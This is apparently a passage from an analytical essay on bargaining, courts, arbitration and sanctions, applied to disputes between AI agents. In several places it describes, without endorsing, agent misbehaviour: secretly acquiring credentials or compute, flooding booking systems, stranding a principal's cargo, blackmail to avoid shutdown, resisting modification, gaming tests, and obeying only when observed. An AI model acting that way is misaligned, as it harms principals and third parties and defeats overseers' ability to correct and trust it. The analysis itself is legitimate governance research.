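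probability of arming = (*sℓ* − *wh*) / (1 − *ℓ* + *sℓ* − *wh*)

probability of war = *k* / (1 − *ℓ* + *sℓ* − *wh*)

### Limiting the damage

Suppose both sides now expect an intervener to limit the damage of any war, for instance by paying for reconstruction, so that *ℓ* and *h* each rise by 0.1. B arms 31.0 per cent of the time instead of 21.6, because a war is now worth 0.315 to it when armed. A becomes more cautious and makes the low offer only 37 per cent of the time, but this does not fully offset the extra arming, so the risk of war rises from 9.8 to 11.5 per cent.

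The first row of the table is the baseline. Each later row shows what happens when one thing changes from that baseline, or two where two changes are listed.

| Change | B arms | A makes the low offer | War | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 45.5% | 9.8% | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| *ℓ* to 0.7 and *h* to 0.9 | 31.0% | 37.0% | 11.5% | 0.685 | 0.265 |
| *ℓ* to 0.7 | 34.1% | 32.3% | 11.0% | 0.685 | 0.265 |
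| *h* to 0.9 | 18.4% | 55.6% | 10.2% | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| *s* to 0.49 | 25.1% | 37.3% | 9.4% | 0.706 | 0.244 |
| *w* to 0.25 | 14.9% | 71.4% | 10.6% | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| *k* to 0.10 | 21.6% | 90.9% | 19.6% | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| *k* to 0.12 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.84 | 0.16 |

Arming and the risk of war can move in opposite directions. If an intervener reduces only the damage of wars against an unarmed challenger, B arms less often, but A makes the low offer so much more often that war becomes slightly more likely. Help that is useful only to an armed challenger, such as military advisers, raises *s*. B then arms more often, but war becomes less likely because A is more afraid of provoking a war. Meirowitz and colleagues' formula implies that aid reserved for the most destructive wars would increase conflict, as the third row shows, although they suggest at one point that it would reduce conflict.

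In the first seven rows the two payoffs add up to 1 − *k*, whatever the risk of war. A can always make the high offer and keep 1 − *sℓ*. B can always arm and be sure of *sℓ* − *k*. Since each side is indifferent between its options, those are also their average payoffs, and *sℓ* cancels when they are added together. Before the intervention, the two sides lose an average of 0.011 to the cost of arms and 0.039 to war damage. Afterwards they lose 0.016 to arms and 0.034 to damage, which again makes 0.05. Each war does less harm, but there are more wars and more arms. The intervention moves 0.045 from A to B and makes the two no better off in total, even though the outsider has paid for the repairs. (The total leaves out that outlay, and any harm to bystanders.)

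*Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) presents a related model with a similar result for peace talks without a mediator. Such talks make peace more likely for any given level of arms. But they also make it less dangerous to enter a dispute, so the parties arm more, and the overall result is more war.

### Why dearer arms can mean more war

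An intervener might try to make arming more expensive, for example with an embargo. In this model, as long as arming is still worthwhile, its cost does not affect how often B arms, which depends on A's gains and losses from a low offer. A higher cost instead leads A to make the low offer more often. If A kept making it at the old rate, B would stop arming, and A would then want to make the low offer every time. The two sides' behaviour settles only when A makes the low offer often enough that B is willing to pay the higher cost. Doubling the cost of arming, *k*, to 0.10 therefore doubles the risk of war to 19.6 per cent.

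Once *k* exceeds *sℓ* − *wh*, which is 0.11 here, B no longer gains by arming. A knows that B is unarmed, and B accepts the low offer. The risk of war falls from almost 22 per cent to zero at that point, and the two sides lose nothing. An embargo therefore has the worst effect when it leaves arming barely worthwhile. In Kosovo, *k* may have fallen below this threshold. Militants there had no more than a few hundred weapons until 1997, and the rebellion followed when arms became available from Albania.

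Meirowitz and colleagues draw the corresponding conclusion about subsidies, and suggest that cheap American weapons for Taiwan can promote peace. Their model gives this limited support, because only one side arms and the outsider has no aims of its own. They do show that the total payoff stays at 1 − *k* when B can choose any level of arms up to a maximum. They prove their result about the risk of war in that more general setting only for a linear case, and check it numerically for one family of curves.

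Inspections do better at preventing war than an embargo that only raises the price of arms. If an inspector has a one in five chance of revealing to both sides whether B has armed, the risk of war in the example falls from 9.8 to 5.5 per cent. The risk of exposure makes it less attractive for B to stay unarmed and hope for the high offer. A can therefore make that offer more often when the inspection fails, without tempting B to give up arms altogether. If inspections succeed more than about 45 per cent of the time, there is no war. Meirowitz and colleagues' formula keeps the rate of arming at 21.6 per cent even then, but this seems to be a mistake, because B would do better to arm every time and get the high offer. Very good inspections would therefore prevent war but leave B always armed.

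### Arming and rescue among AI agents

For an AI agent, arming would mean secretly acquiring something that would help it in a later dispute, such as computing power, login credentials or a hold over a supplier its opponent depends on. In the port case, B might quietly collect accounts on the reservation system so that it could later flood the system with bookings. The cost *k* would include the risk of getting caught. A fight could do less damage if the affected system can be rolled back to an earlier state, if insurance pays for losses, or if a developer restores a disabled agent from a backup. If both agents expect the port to repair most of the damage from a booking war, the model predicts more hidden preparation and more such wars, each less harmful. The model was built for governments and their challengers and comes with no data, so applying it to AI agents is an argument by analogy.

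Rollback fits the model only if the winner keeps what it has won. If the port cancels the fraudulent bookings and also returns every berth to whoever held it before, B gains nothing from winning and has no reason to arm. An intervener that can reverse the result of a fight should therefore do so as well as repair the damage, though how much it can recover depends on how soon it acts. Rollback won't help much with the satellites, since nobody can restore one that has been destroyed.

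Insurance pays the principal, so, like a fine on the principal, it won't change how an agent bargains if the agent ignores its principal's losses. But it could still create moral hazard in how the principal chooses and supervises agents. A freight company with good cover has less reason to supervise its agent closely or to avoid one with a reputation for aggression.

It is also unclear how much an agent would have to give up to arm. Computing power and access have ordinary uses, so arming might require no extra resources. In the model, if *k* is zero or less, B always arms, A always assumes so and makes the high offer, and they never fight. But B is left with a large hidden capability that it could use against somebody else. Arming also doesn't have to make conflict more destructive, since an agent with enough access might win before much damage is done. If 0.8 of the prize survived either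 kind of war in the example, B would arm half the time and the risk of war would be 12.5 per cent.

A developer can inspect an agent more thoroughly than an outsider can inspect a rebel army, because it may be able to read the agent's records and see what it has acquired. But inspections in the model work by informing the opponent, and B's developer may not want to tell A that B is unarmed, because A would then make a worse offer to the developer's own customer.

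Better records would also make it easier to follow Kuperman's proposal and refuse rescue to an agent that brought the trouble on itself. This matters most for the fraudulent kind of moral hazard. If an agent has learned that the port authority steps in whenever cargo is stranded, it could let some of its own principal's cargo get stranded to reopen an allocation it dislikes. The port authority would see only the stranded cargo, but the agent's records might show that it had turned down a berth the day before.

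All these predictions assume that each agent responds sensibly to how often the other arms or makes a low offer. Training might produce agents that don't. If A had learned to avoid confrontation and always made the high offer, B would have no reason to arm and would still collect 0.27 every time.

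## Settling in the expectation of a court ruling

When the expected intervener is a court, both sides know that either can bring it in and have some idea of the rules it will apply. Lawyers and economists have studied this kind of bargaining in divorces, accident claims and wage disputes. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979) examines divorce. By the estimates available at the time, probably fewer than one in ten American divorces involved a dispute that went before a judge, and judges usually approved whatever the couple had agreed. An uncontested hearing in Connecticut took four minutes on average. Divorce law therefore mattered mostly through its effect on negotiations outside the courtroom.

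The expected court ruling affects divorce negotiations by setting what each spouse would get without an agreement, which Mnookin and Kornhauser call a bargaining endowment. In their example, a childless couple owns shares worth $10,000, a court would certainly give each spouse half, and a trial would cost each of them $1,000. Each would leave court with $4,000, so neither will accept less, and they would normally split the shares equally and save the fees. If the husband threatens to sue unless he gets $5,500, his wife can refuse, and the threat works only if she believes he would sue out of spite.

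The couple can also agree on something a court would not have ordered. A father who wants more time with his children can offer money for it, and both parents may prefer that to the standard arrangement. Similarly, a booking agent with a good claim to a Tuesday berth might trade it for a Thursday one that suits its cargo better.

### When a settlement is possible

Suppose freight company A sues company B because B's agent flooded the port's reservation system. (The companies would be the parties in court, whether or not the law ever lets an agent sue in its own name.) Their agents negotiate a settlement. A's agent puts A's chance of winning at *p*A, and B's agent puts A's chance at *p*B. The court would award *J*, and a trial would cost the two sides *f*A and *f*B. A will take no less than it expects from a trial, and B will pay no more than it expects a trial to cost. A settlement *S* is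 possible if

*p*A × *J* − *f*A ≤ *S* ≤ *p*B × *J* + *f*B

and the case goes to trial if

(*p*A − *p*B) × *J* > *f*A + *f*B

The case goes to trial when the gap between the two agents' estimates of A's chance of winning, multiplied by the award, is larger than the combined legal costs. With an award of 100 and costs of 10 each, two agents who both put A's chance at 0.6 can settle anywhere between 50 and 70. If A's agent puts it at 0.8 and B's puts it at 0.5, A will accept no less than 70 and B will pay no more than 60, so they go to court.

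Attitudes to risk also affect settlements. Mnookin and Kornhauser compare two custody rules that treat mothers and fathers alike. The first always divides the child's time equally, while the second lets a judge decide what is best for the child, which might give either parent nearly everything. A parent who dislikes risk does worse under the second rule, because they will give something up to avoid the gamble. If both parents dislike risk, they have more possible settlements to choose from, and if both like it, they will probably end up in court. An agent made cautious by training would therefore get worse settlements where the law is vague, if its opponent knew it was cautious.

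Mnookin and Kornhauser did not claim to have a complete theory, and they thought no theory of bargaining could confidently predict how a given legal rule would change settlements. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, which drew on interviews with a small sample of recently divorced men and women, still left open how much the law influences private negotiations. It proposed that the effect depends on how the claimant frames the claim, how lawyers take part and whom the claimant asks for information. Agents that can look up the law without effort or expense may follow the model more closely than the people interviewed did.

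### What happens when litigation gets cheaper

Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, uses the same settlement model to argue that generative AI will send more disputes to trial. Trial lawyers spend much of their time reading and writing, and AI makes both cheaper. Avoiding legal fees is a reason to settle, so lower fees narrow the range of settlements that both sides prefer to a trial. If AI cuts costs in the example from 10 to 2 each, agents that agree on a 0.6 chance can settle only between 58 and 62. They go to trial if A's estimate exceeds B's by more than 4 percentage points, rather than more than 20. For example, if A's estimate is 0.63 and B's is 0.57, they could settle between 53 and 67 at the old costs, but at the new costs A wants at least 61 and B will pay no more than 59.

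Thompson's argument is theoretical and includes no data on litigation. He cites an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which generative AI made people 12 to 32 per cent faster at legal tasks. Even a 32 per cent saving would reduce costs from 10 to 6.8, and the two estimates would still have to differ by more than 13.6 points. A fall to 2 would require much better AI than that experiment tested, or companies that litigate with almost no human lawyers.

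Making the loser pay both sides' costs, as English courts generally do, doesn't prevent this. Thompson shows that under the English rule the gap between the estimates is multiplied by the award plus all the legal costs, because more depends on who wins. With costs of 10 each, a gap of more than 16.7 points leads to trial, compared with 20 when each side pays its own costs. With costs of 2 each, the figures are 3.8 and 4, so the choice of rule hardly matters when litigation is cheap.

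Trials can become more common without increasing total waste. In the example, a trial costs the parties a combined 20 before the change and 4 after it, so they would spend more on trials only if trials became more than five times as common. This calculation leaves out judges' time, which AI may not make cheaper.

AI also makes contracts cheaper to write, so parties can write more complete ones, which leave less to sue over. Thompson expects this to roughly offset the effect of cheaper litigation in contract and property law, but not in tort law, which covers harms such as accidents, because the parties to an accident usually have no contract. The two freight companies have no contract with each other either, so by this reasoning cheaper litigation makes their dispute more likely to reach court.

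Some claimants sue only to be paid to drop the suit. Thompson adapts a model by Rosenberg and Shavell in which a claimant without a case can file cheaply, and the defendant must pay for a defence or lose by default. If filing costs 1 and a defence costs 10, the defendant will pay anything up to 10 to settle, and the claimant profits from any payment above 1. AI makes both filing and defending cheaper, so the number of such suits could rise or fall depending on which cost drops faster. But the model covers one claim at a time. A company that expects thousands of baseless claims from other companies' agents has good reason to defend every one, even if defending the first few costs more than settling them, because claimants would then stop filing them.

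The main argument against Thompson's prediction, which he mentions only in a footnote, is that AI will also help both sides forecast the verdict, so their estimates will move closer together. To offset the lower costs, forecasts would have to improve at least as fast as litigation gets cheaper. If costs and the 30-point gap between the optimistic agents both fall to a fifth, the gap is 6 points and the threshold is 4, so they still go to trial. Two agents that give the same facts to the same forecasting model might have almost no gap, but cases in which they have different facts are harder.

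### Private information and the cases that reach trial

In Bebchuk's (1984) model of lawsuits, private information leads to trials much as it led to fights when A had to guess B's costs. Suppose only B has read its records, which may show that its agent flooded the system on purpose. If they do, A would win with probability 0.8, and B will pay up to 90 to settle. If they don't, A would win with probability 0.4, and B will pay up to 50. A can demand 50 and be sure of settling, or demand 90 and, if B refuses, go to a trial worth 40 − 10 = 30 to A. If A thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, demanding 90 is worth 60 on average, so A demands 90 and half of such disputes end in court.

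Cheaper litigation makes A bolder here too. With costs of 10 each, the bold demand is worthwhile only if A thinks incriminating records are more than 33 per cent likely, but that threshold falls to 9 per cent when costs are 2 each. Better forecasting of court rulings would not change this, because A already knows exactly what a court would do in either case and is uncertain only about the records.

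If B's records contain no evidence against it, B could avoid the trial by showing them to A. Once A expects an innocent B to do that, it can treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. Private information is therefore much less of an obstacle to settlement when B can prove it than in the base case, where B could only assert its costs. AI agents may keep fuller records than people do, so they could prove more. But B might still refuse if the records also contained its customers' data or its bidding strategy, and A would need some assurance that B had not edited them.

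In models like Bebchuk's, the disputes that reach trial are not typical. In the example, A would win 60 per cent of trials if every dispute went to court, but it wins only 40 per cent because B goes to court only when its records are harmless. Priest and Klein (1984) found a different pattern when trials come from errors of judgement instead of private information. Both sides can misjudge the evidence a little and still expect the same winner in a clear case, but in a close case such errors can make each side think it will probably win. Trials therefore come mostly from close cases, and if both sides have the same amount at stake, claimants win about half of them. The share stays roughly the same if the law becomes more favourable to claimants, because the parties then settle the newly clear cases on better terms for claimants.

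Court judgments include few one-sided disputes, so a forecasting model trained on them could learn that most cases are close. It might then give two agents an uncertain forecast for a case that any lawyer would call hopeless. Adding settlements to the training data would help correct this, but many of them are secret.

Parties that care about precedent can also skew the record. Mnookin and Kornhauser point out that a divorcing spouse gains nothing from setting one, unlike insurance companies and other "repeat players". A company that runs thousands of agents is a repeat player. Suppose a loss would cost B a further 40 in later disputes and a win would save it 40. If A's chance of winning is 0.6, B will pay up to 0.6 × 140 − 0.4 × 40 + 10 = 78, and A will take anything above 50, so they settle. If A's chance is only 0.2, B will pay no more than 6, while A wants at least 10, so they go to trial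 even though they agree on the odds. Because B settles the cases it expects to lose and fights those it expects to win, the precedents come to favour B over time, and later claimants can expect smaller settlements.

### Arbitration in the laboratory

It is hard to tell from real disputes whether an expected ruling makes people less willing to agree, because the disputes that reach a ruling are not a random sample. Researchers can avoid this problem in laboratory experiments by varying only the procedure. Most of these experiments concern arbitration, in which a third person, usually not a judge, makes a binding decision. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can impose any outcome. Critics say this discourages compromise, because parties who expect the arbitrator to split the difference have reason to stay far apart. In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must choose one side's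 last offer, which should make an extreme position riskier.

*An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues, 1990; journal version 1992) compared the two procedures with bargaining without an arbitrator. The arbitrator's idea of a fair award came from the same distribution under both procedures, so the underlying uncertainty was the same. Disputes were much rarer without arbitration, when failing to agree cost people the whole sum. Final-offer arbitration produced at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration, although it was meant to produce fewer. Under conventional arbitration, disputes were rarer when awards were less predictable, which Ashenfelter and colleagues took as tentative evidence that people were paying to avoid risk.

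The comparison between conventional and final-offer arbitration was weakened by a difference in what participants were shown. Dickinson (2004) notes in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution* that people in the conventional treatment saw 100 past draws of the fair award, while those in the final-offer treatment saw past pairs of offers and the arbitrator's choices. The final-offer group may have concluded that awards varied less, and therefore seen less risk in failing to agree.

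In Dickinson's own experiment, everyone saw the same kind of table. He had 48 pairs of students bargain over how to divide $2 in 20 two-minute rounds, five under each of four procedures. One procedure had no arbitration, and a pair that failed to agree got nothing for that round. The other three were conventional arbitration, final-offer arbitration and an untried mixture of the two called combined arbitration. Combined arbitration follows the final-offer rule if the arbitrator's idea of a fair award lies between the two offers, and the conventional rule if it doesn't. In theory, this should draw the offers together until they meet.

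The students again disagreed least when there was no arbitration. Among the three forms of arbitration, disputes were least common under conventional arbitration and most common under the combined form. The difference between conventional and final-offer arbitration was statistically significant in one regression, but not in a simple comparison or once Dickinson controlled for each pair's history and make-up. Most other experiments have also found fewer disputes under conventional arbitration, though some found little difference.

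Dickinson's explanation is optimism. In related experiments with 30 pairs, he asked people what award they expected, on a scale where the true average was 500. Those who gained from low numbers expected 466, and those who gained from high numbers expected 524. The difference was worth 29 cents of the $2, even though both sides had enough information to make the same forecast. Arbitration in the experiment had no fee, so under the settlement model any optimism rules out a deal between people who don't mind risk.

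He also argues that optimists find final-offer arbitration especially attractive because they expect the arbitrator to choose their own offer. His figures give this part of the explanation less support. Final offers were typically about 150 points apart. With offers of 425 and 575, somebody who believed that awards averaged 524 would expect about 523 from final-offer arbitration, 524 from conventional arbitration and 529 from the combined procedure. This matches the results fairly well, since combined arbitration did worse than conventional arbitration more clearly than final-offer arbitration did.

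The experiments are good evidence that people reach fewer agreements when an outsider will divide the prize than when failure destroys it, which fits the earlier formula for the bargaining range. But failing to agree in the arbitration rounds didn't destroy anything, so a group could have more disputes with arbitration than without it and still take home more money. Outside the laboratory, arbitration takes time and incurs fees, and the parties may miss a trade that no arbitrator would think of.

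### A tribunal that cannot enforce its rulings

In trade disputes between countries, an expected ruling can have an effect even when it is hard to enforce. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a government could complain about another's trade policy and a panel could rule on the complaint, but the losing government could block the ruling. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced that system in 1995, removed this power. It still can't make a government change its policy, and can at most authorise the winner to retaliate.

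Busch and Reinhardt (2000) studied early settlement under both systems. They developed a theory of bargaining before an institution that lacks enforcement power, and found that evidence from the disputes was consistent with it. They argue that a complaining country is most likely to win concessions early, before a panel has ruled.

Extending the settlement model shows why this might happen. Suppose that B would obey an adverse ruling only half the time. A trial is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 20 to A, and costs B 40 on average. The range of settlements moves from 50–70 to 20–40, which is worse for A but just as wide. If an adverse ruling would also damage B's reputation by 15, whether or not B obeyed it, B would pay up to 49 to settle. Once the court has ruled against B, settling can no longer prevent that damage, so B has less reason to offer anything. A can therefore gain more from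 the prospect of a ruling that B may ignore than from the ruling itself.

Weak enforcement also makes disagreement about A's chance of winning less likely to lead to a trial, because the ruling matters less if B may ignore it. If B obeys half of all adverse rulings, the two estimates of A's chance must differ by more than 40 percentage points before the case goes to trial. If a reform raises compliance to 80 per cent, A can expect a settlement between 38 and 58, but the case goes to trial if the estimates differ by more than 25 points. So stronger enforcement should help claimants and, for the same amount of disagreement, produce more litigation. If compliance is below about 17 per cent, A can expect a trial to leave it worse off, and B can ignore the threat to sue unless A has some other reason to carry it out.

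Trade data suggest that early settlements contain real concessions. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* examined trade in the disputed products for all WTO disputes between 1995 and 2011. Complaining countries gained disproportionately more than other members after private early settlements, but not after public rulings. A complaining country may therefore want a private settlement for the trade advantage, regardless of any savings in legal costs.

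*Estimating a Model of Settlement Bargaining in the World Trade Organization* (2009) adapts Bebchuk's model to disputes in which governments can compensate each other only by changing their policies, not with cash. Disputes involving larger economies are more likely to end in litigation, and when a large country faces a small one, litigation is more likely if the small one brought the complaint. AI agents could face a similar restriction if their principals let them trade berths but not spend money. In the example with a range of 50 to 70, suppose that B would lose 75 by giving up any package of berths worth 50 to A. B would then rather go to court, and permission to make small cash payments might be enough to prevent the trial.

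Parties who don't trust a court to enforce their settlement can write it so that each has something to withhold if the other breaks it. Mnookin and Kornhauser describe a father who prefers to pay child support monthly, because he can stop paying if the mother blocks his visits. Most courts would not accept the blocked visits as a defence, but stopping payment is quicker and cheaper than suing her. Two booking agents could likewise exchange berths week by week, so that neither ever has much to gain by breaking the agreement.

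### Agents that bargain quickly, cheaply and in large numbers

None of the evidence on divorces, arbitration or trade disputes comes from AI agents. The condition for trial applies to them most easily, since it only requires each agent to compare a settlement with what it expects from a court. But as with fines, legal costs affect the bargaining only if the agents take them into account. If they don't, even slight optimism on both sides will lead to a trial.

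The experimental finding that unpredictable awards encourage agreement probably won't hold for agents that handle many disputes. A person with one lawsuit may accept a poor settlement to avoid the risk of losing. If the award is 100 and the chance of winning is 0.6, the standard deviation of the result is 49. For a company with 1,000 independent cases like this, the standard deviation of the average result is only about 1.5, so the company has almost no reason to accept a poor settlement to avoid risk. If both sides are in that position, the uncertainty of court rulings no longer helps them settle. If only one side is, it has an advantage over an opponent with a single case.

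Whether this optimism carries over to AI agents is much less clear. The people in Dickinson's experiment exchanged numbers through computers and couldn't talk, which is closer to how software agents might bargain than to how a union and an employer would in a meeting. But their optimism may reflect a human tendency to regard whatever benefits oneself as fair. An agent that only forecasts verdicts has no obvious reason to be optimistic, but one that must also argue its principal's case might be, because it would spend most of its effort on arguments in the principal's favour. Companies could test this by giving the same case file to two copies of an agent, one acting for each side, and comparing their forecasts. They could also have a separate system forecast the verdict before anyone assigns it a side.

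The other reasons Mnookin and Kornhauser give for litigation include spite and a dislike of dealing with the other party. Agents may feel neither, but it would be rash to assume this about systems that learned to negotiate from human examples. The remaining reasons, failed bluffs and disputes over things that can't be divided, don't depend on human feelings.

Cheap bargaining should help with small disputes. If suing costs 10 and the claimant has a 0.6 chance of winning, a lawsuit is worthwhile only for an award above about 17, so B's agent can do up to that much damage without fearing a court. If suing costs 2, the limit falls to about 3. Even if more of the large disputes then end in trial, claimants with small losses can credibly threaten to sue, and agents that negotiate at almost no cost can settle most of these claims without a lawsuit.

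That threat may weaken, however, if agents bring thousands of claims and judges can hear only a few hundred, because most claimants then can't expect a ruling in time to help them. A small chance of a ruling works much like a small chance of compliance, so settlements move in favour of whichever side did the damage. Courts could respond by deciding a few typical cases and publishing the results for the agents to use in settling the rest. But a company facing many claims would then have a strong incentive to settle its weakest cases quietly and let the court decide its strongest.

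## What governments, courts and developers can do to an AI agent

In an earlier example, a fine of 30 on each agent made A cautious because both agents took the fine into account. A sanction is any loss that an intervener imposes on an agent or its principal. Before a sanction can make an agent cautious, somebody must work out which agent did the harm and connect it to a person or company. A court or regulator must hold that party liable and collect the money. The agent must also care about the loss, either because it falls on the agent itself or because the agent looks after its principal's interests.

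Small failures at each step compound to weaken a fine's effect on an agent. Suppose investigators identify the right agent 80 per cent of the time, a court holds its principal liable in 80 per cent of those cases, the principal can pay 80 per cent of the fine, and the agent gives its principal's losses 80 per cent of the weight it gives its own. The fine of 30 then counts for only 30 × 0.8⁴ = 12.3 in the agent's decision. In the example where A doesn't know B's costs and there is an even chance of intervention, A makes the safe demand only if the fine counts for at least 12.5. So A makes the bold demand, and the agents fail to agree one time in five. With 90 per cent at each step, the fine would count for 19.7 and A would make the safe demand.

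### Finding out which agent did it

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 whose AI assistant offers to speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. Some of the agents no longer exist, the rest deny responsibility, and nobody recognises the one that approved the change. An investigator would struggle even to say how many agents were involved.

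Arbel and colleagues distinguish between thin and thick identification of AI agents. Thin identification links each act to a human principal, much as banks have to know who their customers are. Thick identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the one that caused the harm. They think the law will need both, because an agent that can advance its goals by doing harm will sometimes do so without telling any human.

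Blaming the wrong agent weakens deterrence even if the guilty one usually gets caught. The prospect of a fine discourages A from flooding the port's reservation system only to the extent that A expects to pay more if it floods the system than if it doesn't. If investigators would blame A 80 per cent of the time when it is guilty and 30 per cent of the time when it is innocent, flooding the system raises A's expected fine by only half the full fine. B might also flood the system from accounts that look like A's, to get A penalised.

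As a remedy, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be a party to lawsuits, but only by using a digital certificate unique to that company. The law would require every A-corp to have identifiable human owners, so the certificate would provide thin identification.

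Thick identification is supposed to follow from self-interest. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost anything, and they would hold both through an A-corp. The agents in charge would share the certificate only with agents that have the same goals, because any other agent might spend the assets or commit offences for which the A-corp would be held responsible. A-corps that shared it with the wrong agents would run out of money. Each remaining A-corp would behave like a single agent, and a court could fine it without knowing how many copies it contained.

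This is a theoretical argument about the long run, and a badly run A-corp could do a lot of damage before it failed. The certificate also identifies an agent only when the agent has to use it, as it would to make a legally recognized contract. An A-corp's agents could still send a flood of fake bookings from unmarked accounts, though the port could respond by refusing any booking without a certificate. Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough companies to adopt the scheme voluntarily, and they discuss ways for the law to require it.

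### Who is liable

As of late 2026, an AI agent cannot itself be liable, because the law does not treat it as a person. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that under English law, AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be parties to contracts. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) points out that agents also lack standing, the right to bring a case. To sue, an agent would have to find a human to bring the case, and Kolt notes that agents can already hire people through websites.

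A court can hold a company responsible for what its AI agent does. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* argues that a judge can decide whether a deal binds the human principal without deciding whether the machine is a person. Air Canada claimed it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a passenger because the chatbot was legally distinct from the airline and responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce*.

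That chatbot only answered questions. *The Next AI Frontier* (Davis Wright Tremaine, October 2025) noted that courts had yet to apply the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems. Under that law, whether a principal is liable for what someone does on its behalf depends largely on what the principal authorised. If a freight company told its agent to get the Tuesday berths without saying how, its lawyers could argue that it never authorised fake bookings.

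Another difficulty is that many areas of law depend on intent and similar concepts, which don't transfer easily to AI systems (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*). Courts in Singapore dealt with a simpler version of the problem in a dispute between Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2, a trading firm. After a fault on the exchange in 2017, B2C2's program sold ether at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. Quoine argued that B2C2 had known such prices could only be a mistake. The courts looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the software, found no such knowledge, and held that Quoine had broken its contract. This test suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it would be less useful for an AI agent, because the people who trained it may have had no idea what it would do in a particular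 dispute.

A principal can sometimes undo what its agent has agreed to. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is in force in every American state except New York, according to Proskauer. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that the act lets individuals undo a transaction made through an agent if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, even their own. This protects consumers but makes their agents' promises less reliable, so the other side may offer less in return.

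Even a principal that is clearly liable can lose no more than it owns. In an earlier example, a fine of 60 on A alone lowered the least that A would accept to 15. If A's principal has only 20, that minimum is 35, because the principal cannot pay the rest of the fine. A freight company could deliberately limit its losses this way by giving each agent its own subsidiary with very little money. An A-corp would have the same weakness unless the law made it hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance. Heavier fines are the usual way to compensate for a low chance of being caught, but they don't work against a principal that cannot pay them.

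### Sanctions aimed at the agent

Governments and courts could also try to act on the agent itself. Kolt's list of possible sanctions includes disabling or deregistering an agent, barring it from certain activities, confiscating its assets, modifying it and destroying it. These sanctions rest on the idea that the law can influence someone who cares only about consequences, like the "bad man" the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes used to explain what law is.

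Kolt sees three difficulties with sanctioning AI agents. Developers and users may not want to build in sanctions that could cost them business. Some agents may become too capable for anyone to disable. And even when a sanction can be carried out, the threat of it may not deter an agent whose motives are unlike those of a person or a company.

How much a sanction deters an agent depends on what the agent wants and how far ahead it looks. If A expects to handle another fifty disputes and cares about all of them, losing its registration would be far worse for it than losing one berth. A ban that starts next month won't deter A if it cares only about this week's berths. Confiscation matters to an agent that will need money or computing power later. Threatening to disable one copy of an agent may have no effect if other copies will finish the job.

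The effect of threatening modification is harder to assess. An agent might be indifferent to being modified, or might resist it more than any fine because the modified agent would no longer pursue its present goals. Even if the threat doesn't change how the agent bargains in its current dispute, modifying the agent can still protect future opponents by preventing a repeat of the harm.

Arbel and colleagues are more confident that sanctions would work. They argue that an agent doesn't need feelings or human motives to respond to a penalty, as long as it is competent and the penalty would leave it further from its goal. They also cite experiments in which AI models, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. This is some evidence that the prospect of a shutdown can affect a model's behaviour. But the models tried to defeat the sanction, whereas deterrence requires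 them to avoid the behaviour that would trigger it.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reject the approach, arguing that agents are software and that incentives and penalties designed for humans are not the best way to manage them. They would rely instead on training agents in values and on APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests. For example, if a port's interface accepts only five open reservations from each company, no agent can flood it with bookings, whatever the agent's motives.

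A limit like this reduces the harm the agents can do in a dispute. If it cut the costs of a fight in the base case from 10 and 15 to 2 and 3, the range of possible deals would shrink to between 58 and 63. The agents would have less reason to settle, but failing to settle would do little damage. The two satellite agents share no such interface, so a similar limit on them would require both governments to agree.

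Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can supervise agents well enough to know when to sanction them. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl think software could be easier to monitor than a human employee. Both views may be right, since a developer can keep a complete record of what an agent did without understanding why.

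### Agents trained to obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose building AI agents that refuse to break the law even when breaking it would serve their principals. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that they start from the law on human agents, who must obey the law themselves and are accountable if they break it. Lawmakers relied on this to stop principals from profiting by having someone else do the harm. If AI agents have no such duty, a principal could benefit from illegal acts that no human employee would be free to commit.

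If the training worked, most of the steps between a harmful act and a felt penalty would no longer matter. An agent that won't flood the port's system doesn't have to be caught, and its principal's assets are irrelevant. Kolt connects this to the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that people in a working legal system use rules to judge their own and others' conduct, and don't just predict when they will be punished. Kolt adds that an agent with this attitude might respect the purpose of a law as well as its wording. By contrast, the security researcher Bruce Schneier expects that an AI told to maximize profit legally would find loopholes, including some that humans couldn't understand.

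Nobody knows how to reliably train an agent to obey the law even when it won't get caught. Testing for this is also hard, because an agent that obeys only when it might get caught behaves the same under observation as one that always obeys. Agents have also found shortcuts that score well on a test without doing what the test was meant to measure.

A law-following agent may do worse in a dispute with an agent that is willing to break the law. If A's chance of winning in the base case were only 0.3 without fake bookings, its conflict payoff would fall from 50 to 20, and B would concede no more than 45. A's principal would therefore lose about 30 by using a law-following agent. Companies that expect this loss have reason to choose a less scrupulous agent, which is an argument for making law-following training compulsory for everyone.

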